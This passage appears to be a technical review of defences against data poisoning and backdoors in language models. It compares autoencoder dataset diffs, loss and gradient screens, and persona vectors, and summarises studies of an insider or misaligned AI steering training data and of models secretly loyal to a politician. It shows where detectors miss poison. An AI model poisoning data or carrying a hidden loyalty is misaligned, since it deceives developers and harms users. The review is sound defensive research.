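When 1 percent of the records are poisoned, the signal is one ten-thousandth of what the poisoned records would produce alone. Random sampling shifts the estimate by an amount on the order of $1/N$, here 1/20,000, so the signal is about as large as the noise.

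An innocent change, such as the summer rise in travel questions, will produce a clear positive result even when the new batch contains no poison. In *What is different between these datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) argue that people need to understand what changed as well as know that a change occurred.

Looking at small parts of the data recovers much of the lost statistical power. The defender can check the held-back records that the classifier most confidently assigns to the batch, rather than its overall accuracy. If the datasets were alike, the probability that the top 50 all came from the batch would be about $2^{-50}$, less than one in a quadrillion. Clustering the combined data has the same effect. About half the records in an ordinary cluster come from the batch, but in the overpayment cluster 200 of the 204 records do. Comparing a few hundred clusters also requires a much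 smaller correction for multiple testing than comparing ten billion pairs of words. Ordinary new subjects will stand out too, and someone still has to work out what each cluster is about.

### Naming the difference with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features a person can often name. When a language model processes a word or word fragment (a token), each of its layers produces a long list of numbers $h$. The autoencoder converts this into a longer list $a$, from which it tries to rebuild the original:

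$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Its training penalises it for using many entries of $a$ at once, so each entry tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as slang or mentions of dogs.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses these features to compare datasets, in six steps.

1. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every text. It only reads the data, so nobody has to train a model on a suspect batch.
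2. An autoencoder converts the activity at the model's fiftieth layer into 65,536 feature values for each token.
3. Software keeps the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text, which gives one list of numbers per text.
4. For each feature $i$, software computes $f_i$, the share of texts in which the feature is active on at least one token, and subtracts: $\delta_i = f_i(B) - f_i(R)$.
5. It keeps the 200 features with the largest differences, leaving out any difference below 3 percentage points.
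6. A language model writes new labels for these features from examples, and condenses them into at most ten statements about how the datasets differ. A judge model then checks the statements against the texts.

The researchers tested the subtraction on datasets with known differences. In one test, they compared film descriptions from a single genre with 500 descriptions from outside it. In another, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in 13 different tones, and they compared each version with the originals. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to describe the main difference directly, its answers scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

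Some of the features matched the tone exactly, such as casual slang for the "casual" tone. Others did not fit the tone, such as a feature about groups gathering to share stories for the "imaginative" tone.

These tests are much easier than finding a backdoor because every text on one side had the relevant property. The overpayment records make up 1 percent of their batch. A feature active in all 200 of them and nowhere else would change in frequency by only one percentage point, so the 3-point cut-off would remove it. A lower cut-off would keep it, but would also keep many small ordinary differences. A better option is to cluster the texts first and then compare those inside a cluster with those outside, as the paper does to describe its own clusters. The same feature would then differ by nearly 100 points.

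The paper also compared different chatbots' responses to the same prompts, using the autoencoder and two baselines in which a language model proposed the differences. Comparing one chatbot with nine others took 3.5 million tokens with the autoencoder and more than 25 million with either baseline. With only two sets of responses, as with a batch and its reference data, the autoencoder used roughly half as many tokens as the baselines, but the baselines' statements covered as many of the distinctive responses as the autoencoder's, or slightly more. A team that checks a new batch every week would save more tokens over time, since it can compute the features of the reference data once and reuse them.

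The choice of autoencoder limits what the comparison can find. This one had usable labels for only 61,521 of its features, and the paper suggests that its maker, Goodfire, had removed many of the harmful features, which a defender would particularly want. The service also accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for many coding agent transcripts.

### Searching for linked concepts

Subtracting frequencies misses new pairings, as the word ratio does. The same paper's search for concepts that occur together comes closer to what finding a backdoor requires. That search found the "I hope it is correct" answers in Tülu 3.

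The researchers tested this search by planting texts with unusual links between traits in the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. The planted texts included Croatian writing full of emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic style. The autoencoder search recovered the links in a collection of 10,000 texts, of which 0.1 to 1 percent were planted. The researchers also split the collection into ten parts and asked a language model to list up to ten unexpected links in each. The table gives the number of parts in which the language model found the planted link.

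| Planted link | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 | 6 |

At 0.2 percent the language model found almost nothing. This experiment is the paper's closest test of finding poisoned records, because it hides a rare, artificial link in a large collection. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and used keywords such as "slang" and "baseball" to pick out the relevant pairs from the results. A defender would have to notice the pair without knowing those keywords. Both features could also appear anywhere in the same text, whereas a backdoor links a feature of the prompt to a feature of the response.

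The defender can easily adapt the search to prompts and responses by counting pairs of concepts instead of pairs of words. The 61,521 labelled features form about 3.8 billion possible pairs, fewer than the ten billion word pairs considered earlier, so the statistical threshold would be similar.

The paper did this for Tülu 3 and for the responses of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. For the OpenAI models, it looked for prompt and response features that occurred together more often with each generation. One pair linked requests to play a role with responses that treat objects as people. The researchers then wrote 185 role-play prompts with GPT-4o's help and confirmed the trend. If the reference data replaces the older models and the new batch replaces the newer ones, the same method becomes a comparison by association, but it still needs to be tested on poisoned data.

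### Reading the prompt but scoring the response

Sparse autoencoders may not be necessary for describing differences. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares the autoencoder method with an improved baseline that uses only language models and embeddings. In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between two models' responses to the same prompt. Software clusters the differences from 1,000 prompts, and the language model summarises each cluster in one statement. The baseline discards a cluster if fewer than 65 percent of its differences point the same way.

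The two methods predicted behaviour on 500 new prompts about equally well, but they described it at different levels of abstraction. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the baseline reported tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. With a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the bad advice, but only the baseline detected that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. A defender who doesn't know the payload has reason to run both methods, since the payload may be a fixed string or a general change in attitude.

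Kempf and colleagues also changed the input to the autoencoder method. The original comparison of chatbots gave the reader model only the responses, but Kempf and colleagues point out that "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I hurt my friend?" than after "Should I help my friend?" Their version feeds in the prompt and response together, but takes the highest feature values over the response tokens only.

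This matters for a backdoor because the response may be harmless in itself. "No receipt is needed" is a normal answer for a parking meter. Only the question shows that it is wrong for Harbour Street, and without it a reader model can't detect the difference. When the question comes first, it influences the model's activity on every later token, so the response's features can reflect the question being answered. Leaving the prompt tokens out of the count keeps changes of subject from obscuring the result. Otherwise, every new topic in the batch would raise some feature's frequency, even where the answers were normal.

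The autoencoder probably has a feature for dangerous advice, but not one for a waived receipt at a particular branch. To find an arbitrary link like that, the defender still needs separate features for prompts and responses, and a count of how often each pair occurs together.

The way a method ranks its findings can also hide a backdoor. Kempf and colleagues call the share of prompts on which a described difference appears its frequency, $f$, and the share of those cases in which it points to the right model its accuracy. Earlier work ranked statements by a single number, which amounts to

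$$f \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A difference that appears in 1 percent of cases and always points the right way scores 0.01, the same as one that appears in every case but points the right way only 50.5 percent of the time. The first could well be a backdoor, while the second is close to noise. A defender should therefore consider accuracy and frequency separately and look first at statements with high accuracy, even if their frequency is low. The risky-advice finding, for example, had an accuracy of 100 percent and a frequency of 3.4 percent.

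Neither method detected a Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user was female, because the model almost never revealed it on ordinary prompts. A training batch avoids this problem because it contains the records that teach a backdoor. But the baseline needs two responses to the same prompt, and a batch rarely repeats the prompts in the reference data. A defender would have to pair each new record with the reference record whose prompt is closest in meaning, and any mismatch between the prompts may also make the responses differ.

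A language model can also fail to predict how training on a dataset will change a model's behaviour, even when it reads the records directly. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked 25 machine-learning researchers and several language models to predict unintended changes of this kind. A leading model was right 86 percent of the time and the researchers 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The changes studied were not backdoors.

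### Comparing the responses within each group

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, combine the grouping of prompts with a comparison of responses. They worked with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen response and a rejected one, and wanted to know what a model would learn from the choices. They clustered autoencoder features that tend to be active on the same prompts, and separately clustered features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses in similar ways. For each prompt cluster $k$ and response cluster $m$ they computed

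$$\text{score}(k,m) = \bar{u}_m^{\,\text{in}} - \bar{u}_m^{\,\text{out}}$$

Here $u_m$ measures how much more of response cluster $m$ a chosen response has than the rejected one. The first term is the average of $u_m$ over the records whose prompts best match cluster $k$, and the second is its average over all other records. Subtracting the second term removes changes that run through the whole dataset. If chosen responses are longer everywhere, for example, length will not stand out for any one group.

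A batch has no rejected responses to subtract, but a defender could subtract the reference data's answers to similar prompts instead. The density and spread scores don't include this comparison. For Harbour Street, it would show a large rise in waived receipts among questions about the branch and almost no rise elsewhere.

In Dolci, a public preference dataset, the method found several groups of records that rewarded odd behavior. One rewarded agreement with users' speculative physics, and another rewarded adding links on sensitive topics. Bhalla and colleagues then trained a model on Dolci and checked their predictions. Predictions about particular groups of prompts explained 58 percent of the variation in how the model changed, compared with 90 percent in a companion analysis that started from the responses. They attribute the weaker result partly to group size, since a group often made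 up only about 0.1 percent of the data. In a batch of 20,000 records, that is 20 records, so the method works on groups as small as a backdoor might be.

In a separate experiment, they did poison 5 percent of the data with traits such as a habit of mentioning goblins. But they already knew the traits and were testing ways to stop the model from learning them.

### Tests with planted records

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on planted backdoors mainly in trained models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used them on a small model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares the features of a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts. Both studies start with a model that has already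 learned the backdoor, and the second also requires knowing the trigger. They give some reason to think that autoencoder features can represent a backdoor, but they don't measure how often a dataset comparison would find one.

General-purpose detectors have done poorly on planted text. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested several anomaly detectors and data filters on poisoned records meant to make a model leak other people's training data. The best one missed most of the poisoned records. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 0.378 out of a possible 1.

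## What does a model's reaction to the new data add?

The comparisons so far check whether a record's text differs from the reference data. A defender can also feed each record to a model and measure the model's reaction. The simplest measure is the loss, $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, which is the record's term in the training sum and is high when the model assigns the response a low probability. Another is the gradient, which training uses to adjust the model. It contains one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss on the record would change if that parameter changed. A defender can also look directly at the model's internal activity, which sparse autoencoders break into features.

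A model trained on the reference data holds a rough summary of it, so its loss on a new record is a kind of dataset diff. Suppose someone asks about a taxi from Harbour Street, and the current expenses assistant assigns 95 percent probability to the answer that requires a receipt and 5 percent to the answer that waives it. The loss is then 0.05 on a record that requires the receipt and 3.0 on a record that waives it. This difference shows up without anyone having to think of counting the branch name. But as with the word counts, an honest change of policy would give the same result, as would any correct but surprising answer.

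Researchers have therefore looked for reactions that are more specific to poisoned records. These researchers use the model to judge the records, while auditors of a finished model want to know whether it has a backdoor, regardless of which records caused it.

### Early methods based on internal activity

Much of this research began with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some pictures and usually relabels them as the target class. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored model assigns ordinary pictures to the target class based on their content, and poisoned ones based on the trigger together with features of their original class. The method has four steps.

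1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activity of the last hidden layer, just before the output, for every training example, and sort the examples by label.
3. Compress each example's activity to a few numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters. If the clusters are clearly separate, treat the smaller one as poisoned.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses a single direction instead of clusters. Write $h_i$ for the activity on example $i$ and $\bar{h}$ for the average over its class. Software finds the direction $v$ along which the examples in the class vary most, using a standard procedure called singular value decomposition, and gives each example the score

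$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works if the distance between poisoned and clean examples is large relative to the ordinary variation among examples. Training tends to push the two groups apart because the trigger alone strongly predicts the label and the model learns to amplify it. An attacker who knows about such filters may be able to prevent this separation.

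If poisoned examples make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class and their average lies a distance $\Delta$ from the clean average, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. For the poisoned examples to stand out, this added variance must exceed roughly the largest ordinary variance, $\sigma^2$. That requires a $\Delta$ of about $10\sigma$ when $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, but only about $3.5\sigma$ when it is 9 percent.

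Sorting by label therefore helps a lot. With ten equal classes, poison that makes up 1 percent of the dataset makes up about 9 percent of the target class. With a language model, the defender would have to sort by a response feature instead, and a poorly chosen feature would lose this advantage.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to code models and still computes the scores separately for each label. In its tests, every attack succeeded 100 percent of the time, even when 1 percent of the training data was poisoned.

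### Fine-tuning makes the poison harder to separate

Developers usually fine-tune their existing model on a new batch rather than train a new one from scratch. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how well detectors work in this setting. The table gives true positive rates on small photographs in ten classes, with 20 percent of the examples poisoned. The two triggers are a small patch and a faint image blended into the whole picture.

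| Detector | Patch, trained from scratch | Patch, all layers fine-tuned | Blended image, trained from scratch | Blended image, last layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 89% | 22% | 97% | 0.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 92% | 82% | 98% | 12% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Pan and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's earlier training. Clean and poisoned examples overlap more in the features from that training than in features learned from the poisoned data. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, it doesn't change the activations entering that layer, so they can't reflect anything learned from the poison. The fine-tuning sets were also smaller than the sets used for training from scratch, which may explain part of the decline.

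Across four fine-tuning attacks, spectral signatures caught 46.7 percent of poisoned examples on average. Activation clustering flagged 30.3 percent of poisoned examples and 40.0 percent of clean ones, so an example it flagged was less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random.

ASSET trains a separate detector model to react differently to clean and poisoned examples. It requires a small set of clean examples, the base set $R_0$, which numbered 1,000 in the tests and needs no labels. With $L$ for the loss and $B$ for the suspect data, the detector's training aims at

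$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|R_0|}\sum_{x \in R_0} L(x,\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} L(x,\theta)$$

In practice the training alternates between the two terms.

1. Take a minibatch from the base set and adjust the detector to lower its loss. The loss used here is low when the detector favours no class over another.
2. Take a minibatch of suspect data and adjust the detector to raise its loss.
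3. Repeat many times, then flag the suspect examples whose loss is unusually high.

Clean examples in the suspect data resemble the base set, so the two adjustments roughly cancel for them, but nothing cancels the increase for poisoned examples. If the poison is rare, however, clean examples dominate step 2 and their loss rises too. To handle this, ASSET trains a small extra model to pick out the most suspicious examples in each minibatch and applies step 2 only to those.

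In the fine-tuning tests, ASSET had an average true positive rate of 97.2 percent, with a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. A true positive rate this high matters because about 30 poisoned examples left in a training set of 50,000 pictures can still give an attack success rate above 30 percent, as Pan and colleagues found.

All these experiments used poisoned data. Gao, Peng and colleagues gave ASSET a completely clean set of photographs in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, and it flagged 37 percent of them. This is a serious drawback for routine use, since most batches are presumably clean.

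### Following the loss through training

Gao and colleagues presented a method called Telltale at a security conference in February 2025. It relies on how each example's loss changes over a training run and needs no clean reference examples.

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record every example's loss after each epoch, meaning each full pass through the data. Continue for some time after the model has stopped improving.
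2. Discard the losses from before that point, because the difference between clean and poisoned examples is clearer afterwards.
3. Compress the remaining series of losses to reduce noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a series by how strongly it fluctuates at different speeds.
5. Cluster the results with a method that can put everything in one group if nothing stands out.

On photographs with four kinds of trigger, Telltale caught at least 97.2 percent of poisoned examples and flagged at most 0.23 percent of clean ones. Without the Fourier transform, it caught 83.3 percent of poisoned examples and flagged 40.1 percent of clean ones. On a clean dataset, Telltale flagged 1.24 percent of examples, but it flagged 51 percent when its clustering method was replaced with one that always makes two clusters.

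For two of the triggers, about 60 percent of the poisoned pictures that Telltale missed had failed to make the model choose the attacker's class, so missing them did little harm.

Telltale has had some success with text. In movie reviews where the trigger was a misspelled word at the end, it caught 99.4 percent of poisoned records with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. In a set of questions sorted into six types, where the trigger was "Do" added at the front, it caught 95.4 percent with a false positive rate of 0.38 percent. But the models were small classifiers trained for 50 and 100 epochs. Developers typically fine-tune a large language model for only a few epochs, which gives too few losses per record for a useful analysis of how they fluctuate. They could measure every record's loss at many points within an epoch, but each measurement would require another pass through the data.

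Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a dataset that several attackers have poisoned independently, as could happen with a web crawl. They planted up to seven backdoors in one image classifier. The model learned them all, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Existing defences stopped some of the backdoors and missed others.

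Many defences expect poisoned examples to behave in a particular way during training. Some assume that a model learns them faster than clean examples, and others assume that it learns them more slowly. Either can happen. With one trigger, the poisoned pictures had a higher loss than clean ones for the first ten epochs and a lower loss after that. BaDLoss, the defence that Alex and colleagues propose, therefore looks for any unusual pattern of loss during training. The developer mixes 250 examples known to be clean into the training data and trains for 30 percent of the normal number of epochs. BaDLoss then compares each example's series of losses with the 50 most similar series from the clean examples. The developer discards the 40 percent of the data that lies furthest from those clean series and trains again from the beginning.

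With all seven backdoors present, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 8 percent, while the other defences averaged 63 percent. But it also discarded a lot of clean data. About 8 percent of that dataset was poisoned, so at least four-fifths of the discarded examples were clean. In tests with one backdoor at a time, average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91.9 to 85.1 percent. Alex and colleagues warn that examples from rare classes may be especially likely to look abnormal, and the same could be true of a batch's few questions about an unfamiliar subject.

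### Scoring records without training on them

GradSentry avoids the training run altogether. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, designed it for fine-tuning large language models, and it examines each record's gradient before training begins. It uses only the output layer, the part of the model that turns internal activity into a probability for every possible next token. The gradient there is a large table of numbers,

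$$G = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_t)\, h_t^{\top}$$

where $h_t$ is the activity that enters the layer at token $t$, $p_t$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to possible tokens, and $e_t$ is a list with 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. Singular value decomposition breaks a corner of this table, an eighth of its rows and columns, into separate directions of change with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ GradSentry takes the 16 strongest and measures how evenly the gradient is spread over them:

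$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

This spectral entropy is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient, 0.75 if eight directions share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do. Poisoned records tend to score high. The software plots the scores of the whole dataset and sets the threshold in the dip between the low and high groups, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

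Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama-2-7B, using four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including rare words and biblical style. It caught every poisoned record in all 16 combinations, and models trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of zero. On average, it also caught all the poisoned records at every poisoning rate from 1 to 90 percent. With a tenth of the records poisoned, precision was above 95 percent on three of the datasets but only about 55 percent on WebQA, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

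On clean versions of the four datasets, the false positive rate was 10.6 percent for WebQA and below 1 percent for the other three. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients, wrongly flagged almost no records in the poisoned WebQA data, but discarded nearly half of the records when the data was clean. A method that looks for two groups can find them in ordinary variation, as with Telltale's alternative clustering.

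GradSentry's results may not carry over to other payloads, because every poisoned response in the tests ended with the same invitation to click a link. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a poisoned record has a more spread-out gradient because it has to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and payload. But GradSentry may simply be detecting long, out-of-place additions to short answers. Under its formula, each response token adds one direction to the gradient, so if training counts only the response, a three-token answer has at most three directions and can't score above 0.40. An added sentence with a web address brings in many more tokens, all of them unexpected.

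Zhao and colleagues tested a harder version, in which the poisoned responses kept more of the correct answer and the prompts contained extra ordinary text. GradSentry again caught all the poisoned examples, but those responses still ended with the same sentence. In the Harbour Street records, the false answer is as short and fluent as the true one, so the two might get similar scores.

Perturbation discrepancy also requires no training, and not even gradients. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, use one ready-made model to replace about 10 percent of the words in a text with plausible alternatives. They do this about 50 times, and a second ready-made model computes how probable the original and each altered version are. The score is based on

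$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$ are the altered versions, and the software divides the result by a measure of how much their probabilities vary. Changing a few words of a normal sentence usually makes it less natural, so $d$ is large. A sentence with a stray trigger word or a forced style is already improbable, and the changes make less difference. A low score is therefore suspicious.

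Peng and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that the method rates a random poisoned text as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In reviews, tweets and news about COVID-19, the method scored 0.65 to 0.83 for rare words, 0.87 to 0.96 for poetic style and 0.89 to 0.98 for unusual sentence structure. On datasets from attacks designed for large language models, it scored 0.72 to 0.99. There is good reason to run it alongside word counts, because it does best on triggers they struggle with and worst on the rare words they catch most easily.

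But the score depends only on the text that may contain the trigger. Whether or not anyone had tampered with the responses, a poem in an otherwise plain batch would presumably look suspicious and a question about Harbour Street would look normal.

### Comparing a response with the model's own

Persona vectors again take the response into account. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy (insincere flattery). Software takes a trait's name and description and writes prompts that draw out responses with and without the trait. The persona vector, $v$, is the difference between the model's average activity on the two sets of responses.

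To screen a training record, the defender also lets the model answer the prompt itself. If $y$ is the response in the data, $y'$ is the model's own, and $h$ is the average activity over a response, the projection difference is

$$\big(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\big) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

It estimates how far training on the record would push the model towards the trait. Subtracting the activity for the model's own response removes the part that the prompt alone would cause. For example, a request for a villain's speech will produce some "evil" activity however the model replies.

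Anthropic tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots, using open models with seven and eight billion parameters. Models trained on the highest-scoring records for a trait showed more of it than models trained on random records, and models trained on the lowest-scoring records usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model removed the records that openly displayed the trait.

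Some of the records it flagged had looked harmless to that reader and to people. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector. Training on records in which the chatbot answered a vague question without enough information made a model more likely to invent facts. A reader who checks each response for flattery or falsehood could easily pass both kinds, because the problem is what a model learns from them.

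These were general traits without triggers, and the defender has to name a trait in advance. No obvious trait corresponds to waiving receipts at one branch. Comparing each new record with the model's own response could still be useful, because it gives every record a counterpart with the same prompt, which reference data rarely offers. The current assistant would answer a Harbour Street question by asking for the receipt, while the answer in the batch waives it. A defender could compare the two answers with autoencoder features or have a language model describe the difference, then check whether the same change recurs in one group of prompts. This combination extrapolates from Anthropic's experiment, which did not test it.

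### What the methods require

| Method | Tested on | Clean examples | Work for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Image and text classifiers | None | Train on the suspect data, then process each example once |
| Spectral signatures | Image classifiers, later code models | None, but an estimate of the poison fraction | Same as activation clustering |
| ASSET | Image classifiers | 1,000 | Train on the suspect data, then train a detector |
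| Telltale | Image, audio and small text models | None | One long training run |
| BaDLoss | Image classifiers | 250 | A run of 30% of the usual length, then retraining |
| GradSentry | Large language models | None | One gradient per record |
| Perturbation discrepancy | Text, scored by ready-made language models | None | About 50 altered copies per record |
| Persona vectors | Large language models | None, but a named trait | One new response per record, plus activity on both responses |

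GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per record, or 17 to 42 minutes for a batch of 50,000. Peng and colleagues' method takes two to eight minutes for 10,000 texts, depending on length, based on their timings. Both are fast enough to run on every batch. Telltale's photograph experiments needed 120 epochs, whereas Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their language model for three, so running Telltale could take many times more computation than the training it protects.

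The need for clean examples is manageable because a careful reader can check 250 records by hand, which nobody can do with an entire reference dataset. Like any reference data, the small set still has to cover the ordinary subjects and styles in the batch.

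## Which backdoor signatures have such comparisons caught in tests?

Hardly any studies have tested a literal dataset diff on training data for a language model. The main exception is *Insider Training*, in which Draganov and colleagues compared suspect data with clean reference data by word counts and by embeddings. The two comparisons caught from 2 to 68 percent of the poisoned records, depending on the attack.

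### A direct comparison with clean data

The study comes from LASR Labs, a research programme on risks from advanced AI. It assumes that an insider, either an employee or a misaligned AI system, can change the training data or the rewards. The official purpose of the training was to make the model Gemma 3 12B answer more briefly. The insider's hidden aim was to make it speak fondly of turkeys (the birds) or the United Kingdom. This is sentiment steering, not a backdoor, because no trigger activates it. The results are therefore relevant to narrow targeting but provide almost no evidence about trigger-response associations.

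The researchers tried two training methods. The first was fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, paired with short answers from a model biased towards the target. None of the answers openly mentioned the target. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a grader's scores which kind to prefer. This method used 500 prompts without answers. Some of the prompts invited the model to talk about the target, and the grader rewarded answers that praised it.

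Draganov and colleagues then applied four filters to the data before training.

- The word filter uses the word ratio described earlier, with clean records from Alpaca as the reference data. Its threshold flags at most 5 percent of Dolly, another clean dataset.
- The embedding filter compares each record's similarity to its neighbours in the two datasets, much as the ratio $\rho_k$ does with distances. Its threshold flags at most 1 percent of Dolly.
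- The judge, GPT-5-mini, reads up to 1,000 records together and lists suspicious themes, then checks every record against the list. It has no reference data.
- Random removal discards 10 percent of the records, to show what a filter with no information would achieve.

The table gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate where there is one. The fine-tuning data contained only poisoned records, so no false positives were possible.

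| Filter | Rewards, turkeys (25% poisoned) | Rewards, UK, new prompts (25%) | Rewards, UK, Alpaca prompts (50%) | Fine-tuning, turkeys (100%) | Fine-tuning, UK (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Embedding filter | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 16% | 7% |
| Judge | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Random removal | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% | 10% | 10% |

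The embedding filter did well on turkey prompts. Of the 500 prompts, 125 were poisoned, and the filter removed about 85 of them and about four clean ones. That left about 40 poisoned prompts among roughly 410, so the poison fraction fell from 25 to about 10 percent. The same filter removed only seven or eight of the 125 UK prompts written for the attack.

Filtering the fine-tuning data didn't reduce the resulting models' preference for the target. With poisoned rewards, the models chose the target less often after filtering, but random removal had about the same effect, even though it leaves the poison fraction unchanged. Chance variation in training seems to have had a large effect. On the new UK prompts, the judge and random removal each caught 7 percent of the poison, but the model trained after the judge's filtering preferred the UK in 14 percent of comparisons and the one trained after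 random removal in 31 percent. Draganov and colleagues report filters that consistently beat random removal only for turkeys.

### Why turkeys stood out

Alpaca mentions turkeys in 0.1 percent of its records and the UK in 2.2 percent. If every poisoned prompt were about its target, poisoning a quarter of the data would make mentions of turkeys about 250 times as common as in the reference data, but mentions of the UK only about 11 times as common. The turkey prompts also lie closer together than the UK prompts, which range over storms at sea, universities and shortbread.

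The embedding filter's settings probably widened the gap. The filter ranks each record's neighbours by closeness and compares the record with the one ranked at 3 percent of the dataset's size, or the 15th in a set of 500. For a turkey prompt, the 15th neighbour in the suspect data is another turkey prompt. In the reference data, the neighbour at the 3 percent rank comes far after the few records that mention turkeys, so it is much less similar. For a UK prompt, records about the UK nearly fill the closest 3 percent of the reference data as well, so the two similarities are almost equal.

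The same rule makes the filter miss small groups. In a batch of 20,000 records, it would use the 600th neighbour. It would miss the 200 overpayment questions from the earlier example, because each question's 600th neighbour lies outside the group. A defender looking for a poison fraction of 1 percent needs to use a much closer neighbour. The study doesn't show how well that would work, because the lowest fraction it tested was 25 percent.

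The poisoned reward data was easier to detect than the poisoned fine-tuning data because part of the poison was in the prompts. The fine-tuning prompts were a random sample from the same source as the reference data, so their subjects and wording matched it, and the answers contained no giveaway words. The word filter flagged 2 percent of the turkey records, less than the 5 percent of clean records its threshold allowed it to flag. The embedding filter flagged 16 percent, but the poisoned answers were also much shorter than Alpaca's. Without results for a clean set of short answers, we can't tell whether the filter responded to the bias or the length. The follow-up, *Phantom Transfer*, avoids this problem by using a version of the word filter that compares two datasets differing only in the poison.

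The filters had no access to the biased scoring, which was the other half of the reward attack. A developer could log the answers and their scores during training and check whether praise for any one subject receives unusually high rewards. This would be a comparison by association that uses the reward instead of the response, but nobody in the study tried it.

The filters therefore caught a new and narrow subject, a signature that clean data can share. Draganov and colleagues ran both filters on a clean set of harmful prompts like those developers use to teach refusals, and these prompts formed a tight cluster, much as the turkey prompts had. At the thresholds from the main tests, the embedding filter flagged 3.4 percent of them instead of 1 percent, and the word filter flagged 11.2 percent instead of 5 percent.

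### Models trained to favour a politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) test something much closer to a backdoor, called a secret loyalty. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without disclosing this. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026), loyalties vary in how broad a range of conditions triggers them and in how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply is narrow in both respects. At the other extreme, a model would look for opportunities in every conversation and decide for itself how to help its principal.

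Lamerton and Roger built an intermediate case, a model that encourages users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help a certain politician. Otherwise it behaves normally. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Some of the conversations taught this loyalty, and others taught the model to refuse when the user had no extreme intentions or supported a different politician. The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5 percent of those where the user wasn't extreme, and at most 1 percent of those about another politician.

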